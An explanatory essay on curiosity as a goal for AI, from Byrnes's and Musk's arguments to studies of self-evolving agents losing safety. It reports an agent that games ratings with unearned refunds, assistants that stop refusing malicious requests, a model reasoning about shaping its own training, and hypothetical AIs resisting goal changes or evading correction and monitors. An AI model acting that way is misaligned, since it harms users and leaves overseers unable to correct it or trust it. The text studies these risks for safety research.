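| New knowledge | Keeps exploring | Investigates | Has no reason to |
| The assigned task | Explores where it helps | Ignores it | Has no reason to |

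An agent that explores only out of habit would behave much like one that wants new knowledge, except that it wouldn't plan ahead to reach something new or find a way round an obstacle. Most experiments on curious agents recorded behaviour while the agents were still being rewarded for curiosity, so the results don't show whether the agents had a habit or a goal.

### Needed early, dangerous later

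Byrnes considers a hypothetical AI that learns roughly as a brain does. One part starts out knowing nothing and acquires concepts, plans and values from experience. A second part, mostly code written by people, sends rewards to the first. He argues in *Two subsystems* (2026) that such an AI would probably need a reward for curiosity early in training, because a system that knows nothing about the world or itself can't work out that looking around would be useful.

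Once an AI knows more, it no longer needs a reward for curiosity. If it is trying to invent a better solar cell, it will look for information, and even for surprises, because it has learned that this helps. Byrnes thinks developers could then switch the curiosity reward off, and that doing so would eventually make the AI more capable. Similarly, Dai and colleagues' bonus for surprising answers helped only when they removed it partway through training.

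Until then, the designers are knowingly rewarding something other than what they want. Byrnes imagines an AI so curious about the digits of π that it wipes out humanity and covers the Earth with computers to calculate more of them. In a milder failure, the AI might ignore the world and spend its time finding ever deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds, or in a simple computer program that it runs internally. Byrnes therefore expects that it would also need a reward for paying attention to people, much as newborns seem to have an innate tendency to look at faces.

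Developers would also have to decide when to switch the reward off. Byrnes worries that they could find the right moment only by trial and error, with systems that might by then be able to deceive them. In his design, values keep adjusting to new rewards, so a taste for novelty should fade after the reward stops. But an AI that already values finding things out has a reason to resist the change, since it expects to find out less afterwards. It is safer to switch the reward off before the AI understands its training well enough to interfere with it.

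This discussion is about an AI design that nobody has built. Byrnes thinks language models learn very differently from that design, because they get most of their abilities by imitating text. Their training text includes many accounts of people running experiments, so his argument that an AI needs a curiosity reward early on applies much less to them.

### Goals that already call for exploration

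A curiosity reward arguably makes little difference, because many different goals lead to the same intermediate aims, a pattern researchers call instrumental convergence. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that wants to cure cancer. It will do better if it gains knowledge, money and influence, and if nobody shuts it down or changes its goal, but it need not value any of these for their own sake. He compares it to a sick, exhausted novelist who refuses to die before finishing a book, as opposed to someone who wants to live because life is wonderful.

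A reward for exploring can add something new even if nearly every ambitious goal already leads an agent to explore, because an agent that explores only as a means to an end has a reason to stop. Suppose it has to choose a material for a solar cell. Material A is worth 10. Material B is equally likely to be worth 16 or 0, so it averages 8 and the agent would choose A. If the agent tests B first, it gets 16 half the time and falls back on A the other half, for an average of 13. The test is therefore worth 3 to the agent. A second test of B is worth nothing because the agent already knows the result, and computing another digit of π is worth nothing because it has no bearing on the choice.

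If the agent also earns a curiosity reward of 0.5 for every new result, it will run any new test that costs less than 0.5, including tests unrelated to solar cells. The objection is right about agents that still lack knowledge they need, but it fails for an agent with a small job it can finish, because a preference for novelty would keep the agent exploring after the job is done.

Byrnes adds that instrumental convergence isn't inevitable, because it depends on how much an agent cares about the distant future. A very curious agent with a discount factor close to 0 would look at whatever was new nearby rather than spend a year getting a better telescope.

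### The proposal for a maximally curious AI

Elon Musk hopes that curiosity will become a goal. When he launched the AI company xAI in 2023, he proposed making its AI as curious and truth-seeking as possible. He argued that an AI that tries to understand the universe would favour people because "humanity is just much more interesting than not".

He gave a fuller version in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It runs roughly like this:

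1. To understand the universe, an AI has to be curious and has to exist, so it will want intelligence to spread and survive.
2. A curious AI will want to see what becomes of humanity, which is more interesting than rocks.
3. Getting rid of people would free up material for only a few more robots, and the AI would lose everything it could have learned from them.
4. It will therefore keep humanity and want it to grow.

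Musk has since repeated the core of this in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), where he named truth-seeking and curiosity as the most important things for AI safety. In Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese translation of a podcast from 20 October, he argues that a curious AI would naturally see human civilisation as a valuable specimen. He expects it to treat people much as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, by marking out a boundary and leaving them alone.

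The company's own wording is narrower. In its 2026 prospectus, SpaceX, which now includes xAI, calls the Grok model "truth-seeking", which it defines as "the active, relentless pursuit of what is objectively true about reality". That definition is about accuracy, so an AI could satisfy it without being curious about people or wanting them to survive.

Musk offers the plan as a substitute for control of AI, which he expects people to lose. He told Patel that it would be foolish to assume anyone could control AI with a million times the intelligence of all living things. He also conceded that his argument is about probabilities and that Grok might not follow its mission.

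### Why being interesting is poor protection

Scott Alexander answered the original proposal in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He pointed out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this curiosity usually harms the flies. A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or make half of humanity suffer so that it could compare the two halves. It might also decide that it could learn more efficiently by dissecting a few thousand people and simulating the rest.

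Interest can also fade once it is satisfied. Alexander notes that scientists have built colonies of happy, healthy rats to see what would happen, then gone back to less pleasant experiments. An agent rewarded for learning progress would also move on once it stopped learning, and one rewarded for prediction error might prefer a screen of static to any human being, because static stays unpredictable.

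Musk could reply that people keep changing, so they would always be surprising. But the AI would compare what it learns from people with what it could learn by using the Earth in other ways. In this table, I is the amount of new information per year, and the totals discount each later year by γ. The numbers are invented.

| Use of the Earth | I | Total if γ = 0.99 | Total if γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
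| Leave people to live and develop | 10, for ever | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Build a giant particle accelerator | 100, for 20 years | 1,821 | 1,981 |
| Scan everyone and run simulations | 50, for ever | 5,000 | 50,000 |

The impatient AI prefers the accelerator to living people, while the patient one prefers people. Both prefer simulations to people or the accelerator. Musk's argument therefore works only if humanity is fascinating and free, living people are also the best available source of information for the resources they use. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues instead that happy, healthy and free people are not an efficient means of producing truths.

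Musk's point about the small number of extra robots is somewhat persuasive. If an AI had the whole solar system to work with, it would give up little by sparing the Earth. It would give up the most at the beginning, when the Earth was all it had.

Patel raised a different problem. Soviet and Nazi physicists discovered real physics, so a mind can study nature rigorously without having values anyone would want in power. Musk answered that many of those scientists were trapped in systems they didn't believe in. That may be true of some, but it doesn't show that good physics leads to good values. He also said that physics is the one thing an AI can't fool, so developers should test its inventions against reality. Patel replied that a working rocket engine doesn't prove that the AI told its engineers the truth about the engine.

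### Installing the right kind of curiosity

Alexander's other main objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI exactly this goal. Suppose developers reward everything that looks curious, and the AI behaves well in training, finding lost Mayan cities and sending probes to Neptune's moons. It might want to understand the world as people do. But it might instead want to be certain of the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest if the solar system were empty. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because new people would make the world more complicated.

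The companion site cites Grok as an example of the difficulty. After xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, it called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. This shows that a developer can ask for truthfulness and get something else. The example is weaker evidence about curiosity as a goal, because a prompt instruction is much cruder than training.

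Every developer has this problem, but Alexander thinks that Musk's plan makes it harder to solve. Companies can practise making AI obedient by using it for office work today, whereas a maximally curious AI has fewer everyday uses that would reveal its faults. If developers later asked it for help with AI safety, it might prefer to study insects. The choice would also be hard to undo. Someone can order an obedient AI to be curious and later to stop, but an AI that cares only about its curiosity has no reason to obey an order to stop.

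### Curiosity as one value among several

Alexander doesn't object to an AI that wants to understand the universe, as long as this isn't the whole safety plan. Musk's plan may not rely on curiosity alone. He told Patel that he would remind Grok to expand human consciousness, and told The Economist that AI should care about humanity. The objections carry different weight against an AI that has other values besides curiosity.

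If curiosity is one of several values, the objection that interest moves on is much weaker, since a concern for people can remain after curiosity about them has faded. Random noise would then waste the learner's time but not replace humanity. Obedience could be one of the other values, which would answer the worry about undoing the choice. However, installing a goal is still just as difficult, and that difficulty now applies to each value and to the balance between them.

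The fruit-fly objection depends on how the values combine. Suppose an AI maximises human welfare plus 0.05 times its knowledge. If an experiment would lower welfare by 10 and add 1,000 to knowledge, the AI gains 50 and loses 10, so it goes ahead. A small weight on curiosity doesn't protect people if an experiment offers enough knowledge. A ceiling on the credit for knowledge would protect them. If the AI got no credit for knowledge beyond 100, curiosity could add at most 5, so the AI would refuse the experiment. A rule that forbids harmful experiments, whatever they might reveal, would also work if developers could define harm well enough.

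### Why a knowledge-seeker wouldn't fool itself

Curiosity has one formal advantage over ordinary reward. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined an agent with a "delusion box", which lets it replace its observations with any others it chooses. An agent built only to observe high rewards will use the box to show itself high rewards forever, but an agent built to seek knowledge has no reason to do so.

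Orseau had defined agents of this kind for worlds without randomness, and in 2013 he, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter extended the idea to worlds with it. Their agent holds many hypotheses about its environment and chooses actions to maximise:

information gain = uncertainty before − expected uncertainty after

Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that a cellar is flooded or dry. If it looks, it settles the question and gains 1 bit. If it uses the box to show itself a dry cellar, it will see that picture whichever hypothesis is true. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the cellar is dry is then:

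(½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 1) = ½

Its uncertainty is the same as before, so it gains nothing.

The result assumes the agent already knows how the box works, since otherwise it would have something to learn by trying it. It also assumes that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, and that the agent updates and plans perfectly. The full version of the agent considers every environment a computer could simulate, which takes more computation than any real machine can perform.

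A trained network doesn't meet any of these conditions exactly. Its curiosity reward only approximates information gain, which is why some curious agents got stuck watching televisions they controlled. Even with a perfect reward, the network might learn some other goal. An agent that keeps its observations accurate could still harm what it observes, as Alexander's dissecting AI would while collecting excellent data.

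### Exploring until something goes wrong

A result by Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter concerns the explorer's own safety. Their paper is called *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2021). An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in the long run, it does as well as one that knew its environment from the start. They consider agents that achieve this in every environment a computer could simulate, including those with randomness, and prove that such an agent will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated. A lever that destroys the agent illustrates the reasoning:

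1. Imagine a second world that is identical except that the lever gives the highest possible reward for ever.
2. Until the agent pulls the lever, it sees exactly the same things in both worlds, so it can't tell which one it is in.
3. In the second world, an agent that never pulls the lever never becomes optimal, so an agent with the guarantee has to pull it eventually.
4. It must therefore pull the lever in the first world too.

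Being more and more careful doesn't help. Suppose the agent pulls the lever at step t with probability 1/t, starting at step 2. Its chance of surviving to step N is:

½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … × (N − 1)/N = 1/N

This shrinks to zero. If the probability is 1/t² instead, the agent has a 50 per cent chance of never pulling the lever. But it then also has a 50 per cent chance of missing the reward in the second world, which it was previously guaranteed to find. No schedule gives it both a chance of never pulling the lever and a guarantee of finding that reward.

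The theorem assumes that the agent isn't already getting close to the highest possible reward in the true environment. If it were, no lever could offer much more, and the agent could safely leave them alone. The lever also has to stay within reach. An agent may avoid destruction because nothing it does can bring it about any longer, which is what incapacitation means here.

The theorem shows that a designer can't demand an agent guaranteed to learn to do its best everywhere and also expect it to avoid every fatal mistake. It doesn't show that curious agents in general destroy themselves. The proof doesn't establish when a fatal mistake would happen, and it covers only agents with that guarantee, which no trained network is known to have. A network whose curiosity bonus fades may stop exploring long before it tries every action, and a language model has learned about cliffs and poisons from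 text, so it needn't test them.

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids this conflict by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake, which is often false outside games. Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor choose its actions whenever it explores. It explores more often when it expects to learn more. Mentee is guaranteed only to eventually do at least about as well as the mentor, so it never has to take an action that the mentor would avoid.

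## Testing a self-directed learner for drift

Since 2025, several teams have compared language-model agents before and after the agents taught themselves. They have mostly measured how safely the agents behave, because counting refused requests is easier than identifying an agent's goals. Safety fell in most comparisons, but the pattern depends on whether the agent learns by updating its weights or by writing to a memory.

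### Learning through weights

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested four models before and after Absolute Zero training, in which a model writes and solves its own programming puzzles. They sent each version harmful requests from standard collections. The middle columns show the share of safe responses, and the last column shows how often the two code models refused to write malicious software.

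| Model | HarmBench | SALAD-Bench | Malicious code refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7 billion weights | 64.0% → 59.5% | 75.4% → 69.2% | – |
| General, 14 billion | 64.8% → 57.0% | 78.2% → 70.8% | – |
| Code, 7 billion | 70.5% → 63.5% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Code, 14 billion | 66.5% → 60.8% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

The smallest drop on HarmBench is 18 requests out of 400, which could be chance. But every model got worse on every test, and one of those tests, SALAD-Bench, has more than 21,000 requests. When Shao and colleagues repeated the training with two of the models and tested them every ten steps, safety declined gradually over the 200 steps.

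A model's share of safe responses can fall without the model becoming more willing to do harm. A useless answer to a harmful request may count as safe, so a model can score worse just because its answers have improved. Refusals are better evidence, and the 7-billion-parameter code model almost stopped refusing to write malicious software. Shao and colleagues found nothing harmful in the puzzles it had practised on. But the training would presumably have penalised a refusal as a badly formatted answer, and so encouraged the model to always produce something.

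They also tested SEAgent, which learns to use computer programs by building a curriculum around its recent failures. After this training, it completed 55.3 per cent of the unsafe tasks in a test, up from 39.5 per cent. Some of the rise probably reflects skill, since its success rate on ordinary tasks in one program rose from 13.0 to 40.5 per cent. But it also carried out some harmful instructions that it had explicitly refused before training. For example, it started work on a user's request to put a horrific picture into an ordinary video to startle people on social media.

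### Learning through memory

Safety can fall further when the weights don't change. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent with 480 billion frozen weights practise repairing software for three rounds and write down the strategies it had learned. With these notes in its prompt, it solved 60 per cent of 50 repair tasks, up from 46 per cent. But it refused only 54.4 per cent of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4 per cent, and fulfilled 20.6 per cent of them, up from 0.6 per cent.

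The notes also made the prompt longer, which might weaken a model's caution regardless of what the notes contain. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents collected experience only from harmless tasks, then received harmful ones. In a further condition, the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows how often four of the models carried out harmful tasks in a web browser.

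| Model | Before learning | With notes | Longer instructions, no notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the notes therefore caused most of the change. Zhao and colleagues tested seven models repeatedly as the models' notes accumulated. The rate of harmful actions rose early and stayed high, without returning to its starting level in any model, and safety continued to decline in runs of more than 800 steps. Giving an agent more notes at a time also made it less safe, even though each note was harmless by itself.

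This is probably because the notes describe how to complete tasks but rarely when to stop. For example, instructions for lighting a stove can become dangerous when someone asks a household robot to start a fire. Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and most fitted this explanation. In 18 to 39 per cent of the household cases, though, the notes had mainly corrected formatting errors that used to stop the agent from finishing. Those agents had become more competent, and may already have been willing to do harm before they had the notes.

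A single event can also change what an agent tries to achieve. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. It behaved safely until some time after round 50, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had begun to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings, and its safety score had fallen sharply. This comes closer to a change of goal than when an agent stops refusing requests it used to refuse, because this agent was pursuing ratings at its employer's expense. But the simulation followed only one agent, and each test had only ten questions.

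### SEABench and its paired agents

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested personal assistants that could revise themselves while working for a fictional user. Each assistant had access to the user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. It could change its operating instructions, the way it handled memory, or its tools, depending on the task sequence. Combining these three options with four areas of life and four kinds of harm gave 48 sequences. In each one, an assistant did five tasks from which it could learn, then took five safety tests with learning switched off. A paired assistant that had never revised itself took the same tests.

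Suppose the assistant helps a user prepare for a medical appointment, and the user praises it for bringing every relevant record together. The assistant might write itself a rule to always do this. If an employer later asks when the user is free, the rule could lead it to reveal the diagnosis along with the date.

The assistants that had revised themselves completed 47.2 per cent of the later tasks, compared with 35.7 per cent for their unrevised counterparts. They also failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the unrevised assistants failed none. These failure rates do not predict ordinary use, because the benchmark is designed to find failures. A program started with tests that the unrevised assistant had passed, then rewrote each one up to five times to find a version that only the revised assistant would fail. The unrevised assistants' perfect score is therefore largely a result of how the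 tests were selected.

The results for every version the program tried are more informative. Out of 3,435 attempts each, the revised assistants failed 1,105 (32 per cent) and their pairs failed 833 (24 per cent). In 514 cases only the revised assistant failed, and in 242 only its pair did. Self-revision evidently raised the risk, but those 242 cases show how much chance affects any single comparison. These rates don't describe ordinary use, since the program wrote the tests to provoke failures. Many of the tests were also rewrites of the same task, so the 3,435 comparisons aren't independent evidence.

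Assistants that could revise their tools failed most often, in 55.8 per cent of the selected tests. One had changed a tool that removed private details by default so that it did so only on request. The pairs show that self-revision as a whole contributed to such failures, but they don't show which revision was responsible. To find out, an experimenter would have to change one item at a time, as the MIT researchers did with their agents' notes.

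### What part curiosity plays

Curiosity can't explain why the agents in the memory experiments became less safe, because they didn't choose what to learn. The coding agent practised on a standard set of repair tasks, and the agents in the other two studies worked on tasks that researchers had supplied or designed.

Absolute Zero and SEAgent chose exercises, but they also received a lot of extra training. Earlier research found that further training on harmless examples picked by people can make a model less safe. An experimenter therefore has to separate the effect of the choices from the effect of the training.

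Shao and colleagues partly tested this by keeping the puzzles and changing the training method. They collected the correct solutions from one Absolute Zero run and trained the original code model to imitate them. The model's share of safe responses on HarmBench fell from 70.5 to 52.25 per cent, compared with 63.5 per cent after the usual reinforcement learning. The training method matters, but the experiment doesn't show whether other puzzles would have reduced safety less.

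Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did the reverse in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, keeping the training method and the number of examples the same but changing which examples the model saw. They picked 3,000 of 15,000 harmless exercises in three different ways, using each exercise's gradient, which measures how strongly training on it would change the model's weights. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after training.

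| Exercises | Qwen-2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Gradients near the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |

The choice of exercises can therefore make a large difference even when the amount of training is equal. Many of the exercises with large gradients required a very short answer where the model would have written a long one. A learner rewarded for surprise might prefer such exercises, because poor predictions tend to produce large gradients. This is a conjecture, since the researchers chose the exercises here.

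Other studies supply parts of the missing experiment. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) covers changes to the difficulty of Absolute Zero's puzzles, but none of its research questions concerns safety. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method meant to make agents safer and two useful controls for it: extra training with the same computing budget, and random selection. No known study separates the effect of a learner choosing its own tasks from the effect of the training itself, though one may exist.

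### A test with three groups of learners

The missing test could start with thirty copies of one model, plus a frozen copy for reference:

1. Build a large bank of harmless tasks with reliable answers.
2. Let ten copies choose their tasks from the bank, guided by a curiosity reward.
3. Give each of another ten copies the tasks that one of the first group chose, in the same order.
4. Give the last ten copies random tasks from the bank.
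5. Allow every copy the same number of tasks, attempts and weight updates.
6. Before and after training, measure skills, preferences and safe conduct.

The second group studies the same material as the first, but in an order set by another learner's progress. Its copies need different random seeds from the learners they follow, since otherwise a copy might repeat the training of the learner it follows. In systems such as Absolute Zero, proposing tasks also changes the weights, so the second and third groups should also practise proposing tasks, and the program should discard their proposals.

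The experimenter would measure preferences by switching off the curiosity reward and offering pairs of tasks that every copy can do equally well, one familiar and one unfamiliar. She would measure safe conduct by mixing harmful requests with harmless ones that look similar, so that a model can't score well by refusing everything. The following results are invented.

| Group | Skill score | Chooses the unfamiliar task | Refuses harmful requests |
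|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | 40 | 50% | 90% |
| Random tasks | 50 | 50% | 82% |
| Another learner's choices | 54 | 51% | 75% |
| Own choices | 58 | 63% | 74% |

In this example, training on random tasks lowers the refusal rate by 8 points, so that much of the loss has nothing to do with curiosity. Studying the tasks that a curious learner picked costs another 7 points. Choosing the tasks oneself costs only 1 point more. If refusal rates within each group have a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard error of a difference between two groups of ten is:

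√(4²/10 + 4²/10) = 1.8 points

A gap of 7 points is then very unlikely to be chance, but a gap of 1 point could easily be. The experimenter should conclude that the harm comes partly from the training and partly from the selected tasks, and try removing the worst tasks from the bank. The preference for unfamiliar tasks has a different cause. It appears only in learners that made their own choices, and it persists when the reward is off, so filtering the tasks probably wouldn't remove it.

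If all three trained groups instead refused 82 per cent of harmful requests, the developers should change the training method, not the learners' curiosity. If only the learners that chose for themselves fell to 74 per cent, the act of choosing would be the cause.

The groups also differ in skill, so the experimenter should save copies of each learner throughout training and compare them at equal skill scores. Suppose the learners that chose their own tasks still refused 83 per cent of harmful requests when their score passed 50, which would be about the same as the random group at that score. Curiosity would then have made them lose safety sooner, but they wouldn't have lost more of it for each point of skill gained.

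A version for agents with written memory would equalise the number and length of notes instead of weight updates. It would also need a fourth group with unrelated text of the same length, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which may help explain any differences between the groups.

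### Models that reason about their own training

All these tests are harder to interpret if a learner considers how its behaviour will affect its training. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes signs of this in transcripts from standard behavioural tests of the language model GLM-5.3. The model occasionally reasoned that developers might train on its answers, so a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. It did this without being prompted to, in test scenarios that didn't mention training or future models.

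The finding matters because a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to protect them, behaving well during training to avoid correction and then pursuing its own aims after release. In the examples from GLM-5.3, though, the model seemed to believe it was protecting goals that its developers wanted. The reasoning appeared only sometimes. The transcripts also came from tests of a finished model, so they don't show that the model influenced its own training.

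Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reinforcement learning, as the model learned to work out what would earn a reward. OpenAI has described similar, sometimes inaccurate reasoning in its own models. For example, a model might recognise a safety test but wrongly conclude that it would be rewarded for obeying every instruction.

GLM-5.3 wasn't choosing its own curriculum in these tests. A learner that chose its own could, in principle, avoid exercises it expected to change its goals, and this would be hard to tell apart from a lack of interest. Whenever the learner turns down a task, an assessor can check its records for reasoning about how the task might change its goals. Højmark and Newman also recommend studying this behaviour throughout training, because a test of the final model could miss it.

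### Remedies and their measured effects

The remedies tried so far recover some of the lost safety. The first three rows come from Shao and colleagues, and the last comes from Bach and colleagues. In that last row, the figure for the unprotected model is the one for random exercises.

| Remedy | Measure | Before learning | After learning | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training afterwards | Safe responses | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
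| Warning about memories | Malicious code refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Warning about memories | Unsafe choices that past ratings favoured | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Exercises with moderate gradients | Harmful requests that succeeded | 2.1% | 12.7% | 5.8% |

For the first remedy, Shao and colleagues waited until the smallest Absolute Zero model had finished teaching itself, then trained it on 1,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers. This recovered 13 of the 18 safe responses it had lost on HarmBench. People have to supply the examples, and a learner that continues to train itself would presumably need this training again.

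Choosing exercises by their gradients requires no safety examples. In a longer test with a smaller model, Bach and colleagues reduced the success rate of harmful requests to 6.0 per cent, compared with 11.8 per cent for random selection. Using the exercises with the smallest gradients reduced it further, to 3.0 per cent, but the model's average score on its tasks was 1.8 points lower. The loss in performance might be greater for a curious learner, because the filter could remove the surprising exercises it would learn most from.

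The warning told agents that their memories were only for reference and that they had to decide for themselves. It did not make the coding agent less skilled, since the agent still solved 60 per cent of its repair tasks. But even with the warning, the agent refused far fewer malicious requests than it had before it kept notes.

Developers can also edit the memory. Zhao and colleagues stored examples of refusals among the agents' other experience, which greatly reduced harmful actions but made the agents refuse more harmless tasks. A more drastic option is to remove the memory, which substantially reduced unsafe behaviour in *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents with flawed memories. But an agent without its notes also loses the skills recorded there, so it is better to find and delete only the harmful notes.

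Das and colleagues tested a monitor that read the assistants' reasoning before they acted. It blocked 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about nine in ten failures that came from revised instructions or memory, but only 55 per cent of those from revised tools, because an assistant's reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside the tool. False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where most outputs are safe. If 100 of 10,000 outputs were harmful, a monitor with the same accuracy would catch about 71 of them and wrongly flag about 960 safe ones.

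### Testing against a frozen copy

Developers can use repeated tests to decide when to stop the learning or restore an earlier version, but the tests don't make a learner safer by themselves. Shao and colleagues recommend testing every change an agent makes to itself before it takes effect, and keeping saved versions known to be safe. Testing at regular intervals may be enough for an agent whose weights change gradually. An agent with written memory needs a test whenever it adds an important note, because it can change quickly, as the customer-service agent did within ten rounds.

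The assessor should send the same requests to the learner and to a frozen copy of the original. In an invented example with 400 requests, the frozen copy refuses 360 and the learner refuses 342. If each had received a separate set of requests, the difference of 18 would be about 1.9 standard errors, which is borderline. But suppose both received the same requests, and the learner accepted 30 that the copy refused and refused 12 that the copy accepted. The standard error is then roughly √(30 + 12), or 6.5, so the difference is 2.8 standard errors and much harder to dismiss as chance. As with a test of learning progress, some of the requests should stay out of the training data.

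The frozen copy has to be the original, not last week's version. If developers accept any update that lowers the refusal rate by less than 2 percentage points, a learner that loses 1 point a week will pass every comparison with the previous week's version. After 20 weeks its refusal rate could have fallen from 90 to 70 per cent, and only a comparison with the original would reveal the drop.
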